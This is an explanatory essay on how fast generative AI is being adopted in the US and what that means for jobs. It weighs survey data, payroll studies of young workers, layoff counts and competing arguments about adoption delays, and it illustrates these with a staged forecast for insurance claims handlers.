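The figures on people and hours below come from a quarterly survey of generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* covers use of any kind, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* covers use on the job. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the hours. The Census Bureau's figure for businesses and Goldman Sachs's count of layoffs appear in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

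| Measure | Latest US figure |
|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI | 61.8% (spring 2026) |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | 45.2% (spring 2026) |
| Businesses that use AI | 25.0% (late 2026) |
| Working hours in which people use generative AI | 6.3% (spring 2026) |
| Working hours saved, by workers' own estimates | 2.2% (spring 2026) |
| Layoffs that companies attributed to AI | 208,000 (May 2023 to October 2026) |

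### Faster than the personal computer

Bick, Blandin and Deming compared generative AI with earlier technologies by measuring adoption from the launch of each one's first mass-market product. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI*, a summary of their work, reports that two years after ChatGPT's launch, overall use of generative AI was nearly double that of personal computers three years after the 1981 launch of the IBM PC, and higher than that of the internet at a similar stage. But at work, AI was only slightly ahead of the PC, with 28 per cent of workers using it compared with 25 per cent.

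AI has since overtaken computers' pace of adoption at work too, reaching 45 per cent of workers in three and a half years, whereas computers took about twelve. *Computing Inequality* (Autor, Katz and Krueger, 1998) puts the share of American workers using a computer at 37 per cent in 1989 and 47 per cent in 1993. Part of AI's apparent growth comes from a revision to the survey, which raised the 2024 figure from 28 to 33 per cent. But AI was easier to adopt, because a PC cost thousands of dollars, while most people could open ChatGPT on a device they already owned.

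Many of these people use AI only occasionally. The polling company Gallup found in August 2026 that 53 per cent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32 per cent at least a few times a week and 16 per cent daily. Not all surveys show that use at work is still growing. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* lists three, one of which recently recorded a fall.

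A smaller share of firms than of workers use AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share of businesses using it at 17 to 20 per cent between December 2025 and May 2026. The share rose to 25 per cent later in 2026, and it is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. Earlier Census figures aren't directly comparable, because until November 2025 the survey asked only about AI used to produce goods or services.

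The Census also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in six months, so their forecasts can be compared with actual use. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 per cent, according to an analysis by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis described by TechInformed. Their forecast at the end of 2025 was almost exact. The latest share is 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months earlier, so in three years they have gone from overestimating growth to slightly underestimating it.

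### Why workers are ahead of their employers

Surveys of workers and surveys of firms give different rates of AI use partly because a survey of firms counts a small firm the same as a large one. If nine firms with ten staff each don't use AI and a tenth firm with 910 staff does, 10 per cent of firms use AI, but that one firm employs 91 per cent of the workers. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), Census researchers found that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 per cent when they weighted firms by employment.

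An Atlanta Fed survey of executives produced a much higher estimate still, with 78 per cent of the labour force working at firms that had adopted AI. TechInformed reports that Federal Reserve staff attribute such differences partly to how questions are worded, how much use counts as adoption, and what the respondent knows. For example, an employee may use a chatbot that head office doesn't know about.

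The rest of the gap is real. Someone can start using a chatbot in minutes, often for free, and benefit from the first e-mail it drafts. A firm that wants AI to handle its invoices has to connect it to the accounts, protect customers' data, decide who is responsible for mistakes and change the work of everyone who deals with invoices. AT&T had to make similar changes around its telephone operators. Kemp reports in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* that in February 2026 half of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 41 per cent said their organisation had integrated it.

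Workers also use AI for only some of what they do. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked people which of their occupation's main tasks they performed and which of those they used AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20 per cent of workers used AI, but there was no task for which more than 70 per cent did, so people doing very similar work differed a lot in whether they used it. Those with experience of AI tended to use it for more tasks, which suggests that learning to use it is a barrier and that use will deepen as more people learn.

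For now, the time savings are small and spread across many workers. About 39 per cent of workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week. Assuming they worked average hours, they used it for about 16 per cent of their time, or six hours in a 40-hour week, and saved a little over two hours. Across all workers, including those who didn't use it, the saving is 2.2 per cent of working hours. In an office of ten people, that is less than a quarter of one job, which is too little to cut a position. A company with 10,000 staff could in theory manage with 220 fewer, but it would first have to combine the minutes saved in every department into whole jobs.

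In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37 per cent of companies reported that AI had any effect on operating profit, and that share had stopped growing. SmarterArticles' *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, in which 89 per cent reported no effect on their firm's productivity and more than 90 per cent reported no effect on its employment over three years. Gains may be slow to appear because of the productivity J-curve, or because AI helps less than its users think.

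### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most discussed evidence that AI affects jobs concerns people starting their careers. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which used records from ADP, which runs payroll for roughly one in six American workers. They ranked occupations by exposure, a measure of how much of the work AI could help with or do, and compared how employment had changed in each age group since ChatGPT launched in November 2022.

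*No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) extends the results to June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Firms seem to have hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more of them, and base pay has changed much less than employment.

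A gap of 19 per cent can arise even if none of these young people are out of work. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in others, and ten move from the first group to the second. The groups now have 90 and 110 people, a gap of 18 per cent, and nobody is unemployed. Something similar may have happened in reality. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse is postponed. An AI jobs boom is here*, from September 2026, reports that unemployment among 20- to 24-year-olds was unusually close to the overall rate by the standards of recent decades. But young people who found other work may still have ended up in worse jobs, as many displaced telephone operators did.

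It is also unclear how much of the gap AI caused. Fortune (2026) reports that critics blamed higher interest rates, overhiring by technology firms, remote work and the after-effects of the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer several of these objections well. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations or control for interest rates and remote work, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

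They acknowledge other problems that they have been less able to rule out. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of it began before AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in their ADP sample than in national surveys. Estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they build the model. They call the results descriptive and say they can't yet establish how much AI contributed.

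The timing also gives reason to doubt that young people were losing opportunities as soon as AI could do their work. The gap reached 15 per cent in the 32 months to July 2025, then grew by another 4 percentage points in 11 months, a slightly slower rate. If AI's abilities had an immediate effect, the gap should have widened faster, because AI improved greatly in the last year. A steady increase fits better with firms gradually changing how they hire, or with a cause other than AI.

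Exposure is also an imperfect guide to use. Bick and colleagues found that exposure scores explained between 5 and 53 per cent of the variation in AI use across occupations, depending on which score they used. Clerical workers, for instance, used AI less than their high exposure scores implied, perhaps because of privacy rules or modest technical skills. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the largest employment declines where people use AI to automate tasks instead of to assist with them. That finding would be informative, but it depends on classifying how people use AI, and Bick and colleagues found that records from different chatbots give inconsistent evidence about which tasks people use them for.

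### Other employment studies

US government records show broadly the same differences by age and industry. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites studies that found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs in both the United States and Britain. SIEPR dates these effects from 2022, which makes them harder to attribute to generative AI, because ChatGPT was not released until the end of November that year.

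In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard asked Danish workers about their AI use instead of guessing who used it. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software development and customer support, and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. They compared users with non-users, and workplaces that encouraged AI with those that did not, before and after chatbots arrived. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours and could rule out average effects larger than about 2 per cent. Workers estimated that AI saved them around 3 per cent of their time.

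This is stronger evidence than an exposure score for people who already had jobs, but weaker evidence about people whom employers never hired, who are the main concern in the American study. The Danish records also end in 2024, before AI agents could carry out long tasks, so the results can't establish what happened in 2026.

Studies of the whole economy have found little effect of AI on jobs. The Yale Budget Lab examined the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch and found that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the change had begun before AI came into wide use at work. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in the ADP sample grew by about 6 per cent, and employment in the most exposed occupations grew by about 4 per cent, according to GPA's *Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment*. Brynjolfsson said in August 2026 that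 "there is still no sign of economy-wide job destruction", in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026).

Beginners could still face a real problem. If young workers in exposed jobs made up 3 per cent of the workforce, an 11 per cent fall in their employment would reduce total employment by only about 0.3 per cent, even if none of them found other work.

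### Software developers

Software development should be one of the first occupations in which AI reduces employment. AI now writes much of the code, and developers don't need a licence to use it, whereas a licensed radiologist has to sign off on scans.

So far, the number of software developers has grown. Smith (2026), in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, cites a chart from August 2026 showing developers' share of the American labour force near its record high and rising steeply. Smith argues that developers have replaced typing code with other tasks, such as deciding what to ask AI to build, checking the result and fitting it into a product. Cheaper code may also lead companies to order more of it. But many developers work on AI itself, and their jobs depend on an investment boom that may not last.

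The first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* found that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 per cent between its peak in late 2022 and July 2025, while older developers' employment held up. According to Lichtenberg, unemployment among young technology workers has risen and is now higher than among technology workers in general. Beginners have higher unemployment in most fields, so this may only mean that technology has become like other fields.

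The whole occupation can grow while its youngest members lose ground. If 10 of 100 developers are under 26 and their number falls by a fifth, while the number of older developers rises by a tenth, the total becomes

8 + 99 = 107

AI may have taken over the simple coding that companies used to give to beginners. But hiring began to fall when AI could do little more than complete a few lines of code, just after technology firms had hired unusually large numbers of people. AI is therefore a more convincing explanation for weak hiring in 2026 than in 2023.

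Developers' pay shows no sign of collapse. The median developer earned $135,980 in May 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of developers will grow by 10 per cent between 2025 and 2035. However, the pay figure predates the latest AI agents, and the projection is itself a forecast. Payroll data up to June 2026 also show little change in base pay across occupations exposed to AI, but base pay excludes the bonuses and shares that make up much of developers' pay at large technology firms.

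### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Goldman's count of 208,000 layoffs covers only those that companies announced and attributed to AI. Lichtenberg points out that it leaves out jobs that companies never advertised and teams that shrank as people left. It may also include people who would have lost their jobs anyway, since blaming AI can sound better to investors than admitting weak sales or careless hiring.

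The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 announced job cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, about 40 per cent of that month's total, but only 1,265 in October. A thirtyfold drop in five months is hard to explain by changes in what AI can do. The count depends on when large companies announce cuts and on the reasons they choose to give.

Even a sincere explanation can be ambiguous. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said in April that AI was taking the money for jobs whether or not it was replacing the jobs themselves. If a company dismisses an accountant to pay for data centres, the accountant has lost a job because of AI, but AI hasn't taken over the work. This isn't technological substitution, and forecasters can't use it to predict when AI will be able to do accounting.

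Job losses attributed to AI are also small relative to the American economy. The Economist put announced AI-related cuts at an average of 16,000 a month in 2026, while American employers shed about 1.7 million workers in a typical month. Goldman estimated in June that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month, after allowing for jobs it created there.

### The Economist's million new jobs

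In the same article, The Economist estimated that AI had created about a million American jobs, compared with roughly 200,000 layoffs attributed to it since mid-2023. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show that AI creates five jobs for every one it destroys.

The figure of one million jobs appears to come largely from two comparisons, which together give 1.05 million. Since 2023, five industries involved in building data centres had added about 320,000 more jobs than wider trends in construction and manufacturing would suggest. Since 2022, engineers, software developers, mathematicians and data scientists had gained about 730,000 more jobs than they would have at the growth rate of professional jobs in general. A researcher at the Burning Glass Institute also reached about a million by using career histories to identify jobs that would not exist without AI.

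The Economist acknowledged that AI didn't create all of the jobs in either comparison. Some of the builders were working on power grids and ordinary factories, and construction work ends when the building is finished. Software jobs had grown faster than other professional jobs for decades before ChatGPT, so much of their extra growth might have happened anyway.

The job losses would also look larger if The Economist had counted them in the same way. It reports that the number of customer-service workers has dropped by roughly a tenth since the start of 2023, and the number of secretaries and administrative assistants by 15 per cent. These occupations are large, so the losses come to several hundred thousand jobs, though the number of secretaries was falling long before generative AI. Neither count can establish how many of these gains and losses AI caused, and so whether it has created more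 jobs than it has destroyed.

The labour market has also weakened since the article appeared. American employers added 162,000 jobs in August 2026 but cut 6,000 in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000. Jobs connected with data centres were still growing. One month's figures, good or bad, don't show whether AI is destroying jobs.

### Early, wrong or slow to start

Suppose someone forecast in 2023 that AI would eliminate a fifth of office jobs by 2030. The small effects up to 2026 are compatible with at least three outcomes:

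- The forecast is too early. AI eliminates the jobs, but not until the 2040s.
- The forecast is wrong about the effect. AI changes most office jobs and leaves about as many people doing them.
- The forecast is right, because change starts slowly and then speeds up. Firms spend years reorganising and then cut jobs within a short time.

*AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman's Joseph Briggs found companies have historically saved layoffs due to automation for downturns. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the bank expects the current market, with little hiring and little firing, to last one more year. Sceptics reply that managers keep people for reasons that have little to do with output. A recession would help to test Goldman's theory that AI layoffs will wait for a downturn, but the results would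 be hard to interpret, because firms hire fewer beginners in every recession and would be tempted to blame AI for cuts they had to make anyway.

National employment figures could easily miss the start of a decline. The official estimate of each month's change in American jobs has a margin of error of more than 100,000, about ten times the monthly effect that Goldman attributes to AI. Payroll records can reveal smaller changes in particular groups. If experienced workers in exposed occupations also began to fall behind, that would suggest the effect was spreading beyond beginners. If the gap among young workers stopped growing while AI use continued to rise, it would be harder to argue that large job losses were coming.

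Brynjolfsson has forecast that unemployment in 2030 will be unremarkable and "somewhere in its historical range", while Amodei has warned that it could reach 10 to 20 per cent by the same year. The two forecasts overlap, although they sound opposed, because American unemployment reached 10.8 per cent in 1982. A rate of 10 per cent in 2030 would fall within both ranges.

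## Whether past delays will apply to AI and labour

Whether unemployment in 2030 is closer to Brynjolfsson's forecast or to Amodei's depends on both how good AI becomes and how long employers take to adopt it. Employers took decades to adopt automatic telephone switchboards, electric factory motors and mechanical cotton pickers. Some researchers expect similar delays with AI, while others think it removes most of the obstacles that delayed those machines.

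### The case for long delays

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that organisations and the people in them change more slowly than the technology, and will therefore determine how fast that transformation happens. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years. They don't treat such bottlenecks as permanent, since regulators could redesign trials or accept more testing by computer simulation. That makes their view more plausible, but it also makes it harder to predict when the changes will happen.

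Narayanan and Kapoor set out the basic argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Safety was a major reason. One tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Rinehart (2024), in *To Understand AI Adoption, Focus on the Interdependencies*, draws a similar lesson from switchboards, dynamos and tractors, and thinks adoption often takes two or three decades.

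Jobs may also be hard to split into separate tasks. *Messy Jobs* (2026), a book by the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, argues that AI can automate a task without automating the job around it. Their paper *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* argues that the effect on an occupation depends on how hard it is to separate the task from the rest of the job. If the task is easy to separate, the job is a "weak bundle", and AI takes the task and leaves a narrower job. In a "strong bundle", where separation is hard, the worker keeps the whole job and uses AI for part of it.

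Garicano compares travel agents with accountants in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*. Booking flights and hotels was easy to separate from the rest of a travel agent's work, and the number of American travel agents is now more than 60 per cent below its dot-com peak. Frey and Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94 per cent probability of automation in 2013, but there are still 1.6 million of them, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that their number will grow by 5 per cent by 2034. It expects the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks, whose work is easier to separate, to fall by 6 per cent.

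He names three things that hold a bundle together:

- Nobody knows in advance which tasks a customer will need. A routine call about a bug may turn up a much harder problem with the account, and passing the customer back and forth between AI and a person is expensive.
- Doing one task can make a person better at another. A radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan better than one who sees only the image.
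- When AI drafts something and a person signs it, it is hard to work out who caused a mistake. Banks and regulators want someone they can hold responsible.

Garicano also thinks companies will still need managers to settle conflicts between departments. People accept a decision they dislike more readily if the person who made it can be fired or sued for it. The courts, licences and company registers that make human managers accountable took centuries to build, and AI has no equivalent.

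Garicano calls the travel agent's bundle weak and the accountant's strong after seeing what happened to each, which weakens this theory. Adner and Kapoor's ratings of chip-making equipment had the same problem. In Markus' Academy's summary of one of his talks, *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano says there is little good research on which bundles will survive. He still expects jobs made up of clean, checkable tasks to remain only a few per cent of the total. The strength of a bundle also depends on how hard it is to pass work between people and AI, which could become much easier as AI improves.

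### The case for short delays

The fullest published argument for a fast change is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. It mainly claims that the boldest users, rather than the most cautious, set the pace of adoption. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis predictor, but the reply cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors were already using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through an institution. It also argues that because AI is so general and in some ways like a person, a lawyer can consult it much as he would a paralegal, with little to install or learn. The group concedes that there are more barriers in industry, where factories may need robots and new layouts.

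Scott Alexander argues in *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that "AI can orchestrate its own diffusion." A company that adopted computers had to find IT staff, security experts and specialist software. A sufficiently capable AI could do that work itself, connect itself to the company's systems and plan staff training. AI also needs little new equipment. AT&T had to rewire exchanges and reprint directories before customers could dial, but an office can use AI over its existing internet connection, and AI can operate software designed for people.

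According to Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Amodei agrees that slow adoption will delay AI's effect on jobs, which is why he gave his forecast for entry-level jobs a range of one to five years. But where established companies hesitate, he expects start-ups to help them connect AI to their work or, if that fails, to replace those companies. Whole organisations could then disappear before AI replaces the individual jobs within them.

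Much of the evidence for this view concerns the use of AI rather than the replacement of workers. A doctor who asks ChatGPT to check a treatment plan is still treating the patient. Nearly half of American workers use AI for their jobs and save about 2 per cent of all working hours, so adoption can be fast while displacement is slow. Whether this continues depends on which of the old causes of delay still apply.

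### Readiness

AI improves fastest where it can practise quickly and safely. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts AlphaZero, a program that needed three hours of training to play chess better than any human, with Waymo's cars, which have been in development for about 20 years. A chess program can lose a million games against itself without harming anyone, but a car has to learn partly on real roads. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the need to learn on real roads can't be the whole explanation. It argues that AI is slow because it needs far more examples than a person does, and that this could change. That is a fair point, but nobody knows when AI will need fewer examples.

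The same contrast exists within office work. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. They had AI agents research and write papers, which expert reviewers rejected. AI has therefore weakened this cause of delay for mathematics and much of programming, but it remains for care work, driving and many jobs that depend on judgement.

Even as AI becomes able to do more of a job, the savings may come late. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model work as a sequence of steps. When AI can do several steps in a row, they form a chain that runs without a person in the middle. Suppose a piece of work has ten steps that each take a person 10 minutes, and someone must spend 8 minutes checking the result of each unbroken run of AI steps.

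| Steps AI can do | Minutes of a person's time |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 | 50 + (5 × 8) = 90 |
| 1 to 5, 7 and 9 | 30 + (3 × 8) = 54 |
| All ten | 8 |

Automating the first five steps saves only 10 minutes, while automating the other five saves 82. An employer who extended the early trend would badly underestimate what was coming. (The example assumes that one short check is enough for a run of ten steps, which requires AI to make very few mistakes.)

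### Complements

AI can build some of its own complements. The clearest examples come from software, where engineers used AI in 2026 to rewrite some very large programs. Many companies adopt new tools slowly because their old systems are hard to connect or replace, and such rewrites make that obstacle smaller.

But someone rewriting a program can test the new version against the old one, which already works, while a company reorganising its claims department has nothing similar to test against. AI can draft the new procedures, but it can't grant itself a licence or make a court accept its signature.

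Speeding up only some complements has a limited effect. In the earlier example, a machine and its three complements each had an 80 per cent chance of being ready within five years, so all four would be ready with a probability of 41 per cent. If AI raises the chance to 95 per cent for two technical complements but leaves legal approval at 80, the result is

0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.58

or 58 per cent. If the two technical complements were certain to be ready, the figure would still be only 64 per cent.

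Some complements were in place before AI arrived. UCLA Anderson Review describes a study suggesting that firms that had built systems for remote work during the pandemic found it easier to adopt AI, and now appear to be replacing remote jobs faster than office jobs. That makes sense, because managers of remote staff had already digitised the work. But many employers were calling people back to the office at the same time, which would reduce the number of remote jobs even without AI.

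### When the incumbent is a worker with AI

Makers of old lithography machines kept them competitive with better lenses and masks. Workers can also improve, and one of the main ways is to use AI themselves, so AI working alone has to compete with a person using AI.

Suppose an insurer spends $10 per claim when a person settles it and $7 when AI settles it alone, including the cost of the AI's mistakes. A person using AI might settle twice as many claims, so each would cost $5 in wages and $1 for the AI, or $6 in total. The insurer would then still employ claims handlers, but it would need only half as many for the same number of claims. An older machine that is improved can keep its whole market, but workers who become more productive can all keep their jobs only if demand grows as fast as output per worker.

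In radiology, demand has caught up with the technology. Fortune (2026) reports that Torsten Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, expects this to happen widely. He expects cheaper legal services, for example, to lead to more lawyers. The same article quotes Amodei warning that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, so demand may not have time to catch up.

The worker's advantage can also end suddenly. Garicano uses the term "autonomy threshold" for the level of ability at which AI can finish the work alone. AI below the threshold helps the worker, as cruise control helps a driver, while AI above it replaces the worker, as a self-driving car does. If the cost of AI working alone fell from 7 to 5, the insurer would no longer need the person, whose job had looked safe shortly before. AI therefore strengthens this cause of delay only while people add something to its work.

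Workers can also compete with machines by accepting lower pay. This can postpone job losses, but only by making the jobs worse. The pay of cotton pickers fell by almost a third while machines were replacing them.

### Costs and reorganisation

Horses and steam engines stayed in use partly because their owners had already paid for them. Workers don't have this protection, because an employer has to go on paying their wages. Under the replacement rule, a wage is almost entirely a running cost, so AI only has to cost less than the worker's full cost, rather than less than a small part of it. Severance pay and notice periods delay replacement somewhat, but much less than a factory full of working machinery does. Companies can also rent AI by the month instead of buying expensive equipment. For both reasons, cost is a weaker cause of delay for AI than it was for earlier technologies.

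Existing companies still face the cost of reorganising, and they may postpone it if they expect next year's AI to need different procedures, as the buyers Rosenberg described waited for a better machine. New firms avoid this cost, like the manufacturers who laid out new factories for electric motors, but they still need time to win customers. A start-up with 1 per cent of its market that doubled its share every year would need more than five and a half years to reach half, and very few companies grow that fast for that long.

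Reorganisation doesn't always remove jobs. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) reviews research showing that AI can split jobs and regroup their tasks without fully automating any of them. AI can also make combining jobs cheaper. In Demirer and colleagues' model, the wage bill for a job is the total skill it requires multiplied by the time it takes. Suppose two tasks have skill costs of 2 and 3 and take 4 and 5 hours. The wage bill is 45 if they form one job and 23 if they are separate jobs. If AI reduces the skill or time either task requires, that gap narrows.

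| | Before AI | AI halves the skill needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate jobs | (2 × 4) + (3 × 5) + 15 for handing over work = 38 | (1 × 4) + (1.5 × 5) + 15 = 26.5 |
| One combined job | (2 + 3) × 9 = 45 | (1 + 1.5) × 9 = 22.5 |

When an employer that used to keep two specialists prefers to have one person do both tasks, one occupation may vanish from the statistics even though people still do all of its work. Scoring forecasts by counting job titles can therefore give misleading results.

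### Habits and shared routines

AI weakens private habits and the reluctance to experiment, since anyone can try a chatbot in a few minutes without asking an employer. The figure of 76 per cent for doctors is reasonable evidence of this. AI does less to change routines that people share. A clerk can change how he writes letters, but he can't make auditors accept an unsigned report.

Some resistance may reflect a lasting preference for human work rather than habit. Garicano cites an experiment by Alex Imas and Graelin Mandel in which people paid extra for a scarce item, but the premium was half as large if a machine had made it. If customers value having a person do the work, as they may in teaching or therapy, that preference could protect some jobs permanently. A forecaster who mistakes it for habit will expect it to fade and predict substitution too early.

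### What a panel of forecasters expects

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026 it asked when a commercially available AI system would be able to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The system could cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

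The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047. News reports can easily omit the assumption. Without it, someone with the median expert's views would give a 50 per cent chance only by a date between 2050 and 2065, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 per cent (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5).

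Even this date only marks when AI will be able to do the work. The definition doesn't require anyone to have lost a job, and if AI costs five times as much as a person, hardly any employer will use it to save on wages. But some jobs could also be lost before 2050, because the definition covers *every* mainly non-physical occupation, and AI could outperform claims handlers long before it outperforms judges.

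The panel may also be underestimating the pace of AI progress. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts were for far slower progress than AI company leaders expected when they warned that superintelligence was imminent. The leaders may have been wrong, but one of the panel's forecasts already looks too low. In the 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by the end of the year. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. However, these tasks have checkable answers, while the panel's main question covers every kind of office work.

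### A staged forecast

Alexander's forecast is rough, but it is a good model because it dates the stages separately, so a reader can disagree with one number without rejecting the rest. He gives a 50 per cent chance that by 2034 AI will be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. He then gives a 25 per cent chance that the gap between that date and the year when AI actually does half of them will be under 3 years, and a 50 per cent chance that it will be under 10. He based the 10 years on personal computers, which took about 20 years to spread to most jobs, and on the faster growth of AI so far. He considers regulation the main reason the gap might be longer.

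The same method works for a single occupation. All the numbers below are invented. Suppose AI can do the work of an insurance claims handler in 2028, and that the displacement date is the year when employment in the occupation has fallen by 30 per cent. Regulators and the insurers' own lawyers need one to four years to approve the change. Reorganising the work takes two to eight years. Insurers then stop hiring and wait for staff to leave, which takes three to ten years. (A 30 per cent reduction takes about three years if 11 per cent leave each year, and ten if 3.5 per cent do.)

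| How the stages fit together | Earliest date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Each waits for the one before | 2028 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 2034 | 2028 + 4 + 8 + 10 = 2050 |
| Approval comes first, then the other two overlap | 2028 + 1 + 3 = 2032 | 2028 + 4 + 10 = 2042 |
| All three start together | 2028 + 3 = 2031 | 2028 + 10 = 2038 |

Overlap between the three stages has the largest effect on the latest date, making it 12 years earlier. The difference between fast and slow is 7 years for staff turnover, 6 for reorganisation and 3 for approval. If all three stages start together, the date depends on the longest one. That is turnover in both the earliest and the latest case, but an eight-year reorganisation would take longer than a three-year turnover. Some overlap is likely, because an insurer that knows the change is coming can stop replacing staff who leave while it waits for approval.

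Staff turnover is also the easiest stage for an employer to shorten. If insurers dismissed people within a year instead of waiting for them to leave, the range for stages that follow one another would move from 2034–2050 to roughly 2031–2041. But the example assumes that the number of claims stays the same. Handling that number would take 70 per cent of the staff, so if claims grew by 43 per cent over the period, employment wouldn't fall.

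### Using such a forecast

Forecasters can date each stage separately, so that news about one changes only that part of the forecast. If AI can do a claims handler's work in 2027, the whole schedule moves forward by a year, but approval still takes as long as before.

The forecast is best given as a range, though its extremes are unlikely. If each of the three delays has a one-in-ten chance of being as long as its upper figure, and the delays are independent, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that all three will be that long. But they probably aren't fully independent, since a serious AI error could make both regulators and employers more cautious. Long delays may therefore occur together, so it would be wrong to narrow the range to a few years in the middle.

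Forecasts should state in advance what would show that a stage is under way. Total employment changes last, so it is a poor early sign.

| Stage | Early sign for claims handling |
|---|---|
| Capability | AI settles a growing share of ordinary claims without a person stepping in |
| Approval | Regulators accept decisions that no employee has signed |
| Reorganisation | Insurers advertise for people to supervise AI or handle only disputed claims |
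| Staff turnover | Insurers stop replacing handlers who leave |

Finally, it makes sense to prepare for change that starts slowly and then speeds up. Long chains of automated steps, a new rule or a recession could each turn years of small effects into rapid job losses. The *'tech economics' directory*, a collection of notes by the writer Gwern Branwen, gives another reason: companies are so thoroughly built around people that better technology can pile up unused until a crisis forces them to change. Governments can design retraining schemes before they need them and begin spending when the early signs appear. People choosing a career can favour shorter training, or skills that are useful in more than one occupation.

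Suppose that, in the claims example, approval takes two years, reorganisation takes four and neither overlaps with anything else. Employment would then stay level until 2034 and fall by 30 per cent in about three years. Anyone who looked only at the number of claims handlers in 2033 would conclude that the forecast had failed.
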